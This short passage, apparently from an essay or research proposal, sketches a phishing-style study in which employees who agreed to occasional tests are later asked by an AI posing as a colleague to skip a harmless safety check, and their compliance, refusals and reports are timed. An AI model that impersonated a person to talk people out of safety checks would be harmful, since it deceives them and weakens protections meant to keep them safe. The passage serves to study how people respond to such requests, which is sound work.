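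The most informative substitute would probably be an exercise modelled on the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Employees would agree to occasional tests without being told when they would happen. Weeks later, an AI posing as a colleague would ask them to skip a realistic safety check that could be missed without harm. Researchers would record who complied, who refused and who reported the request, and how quickly.
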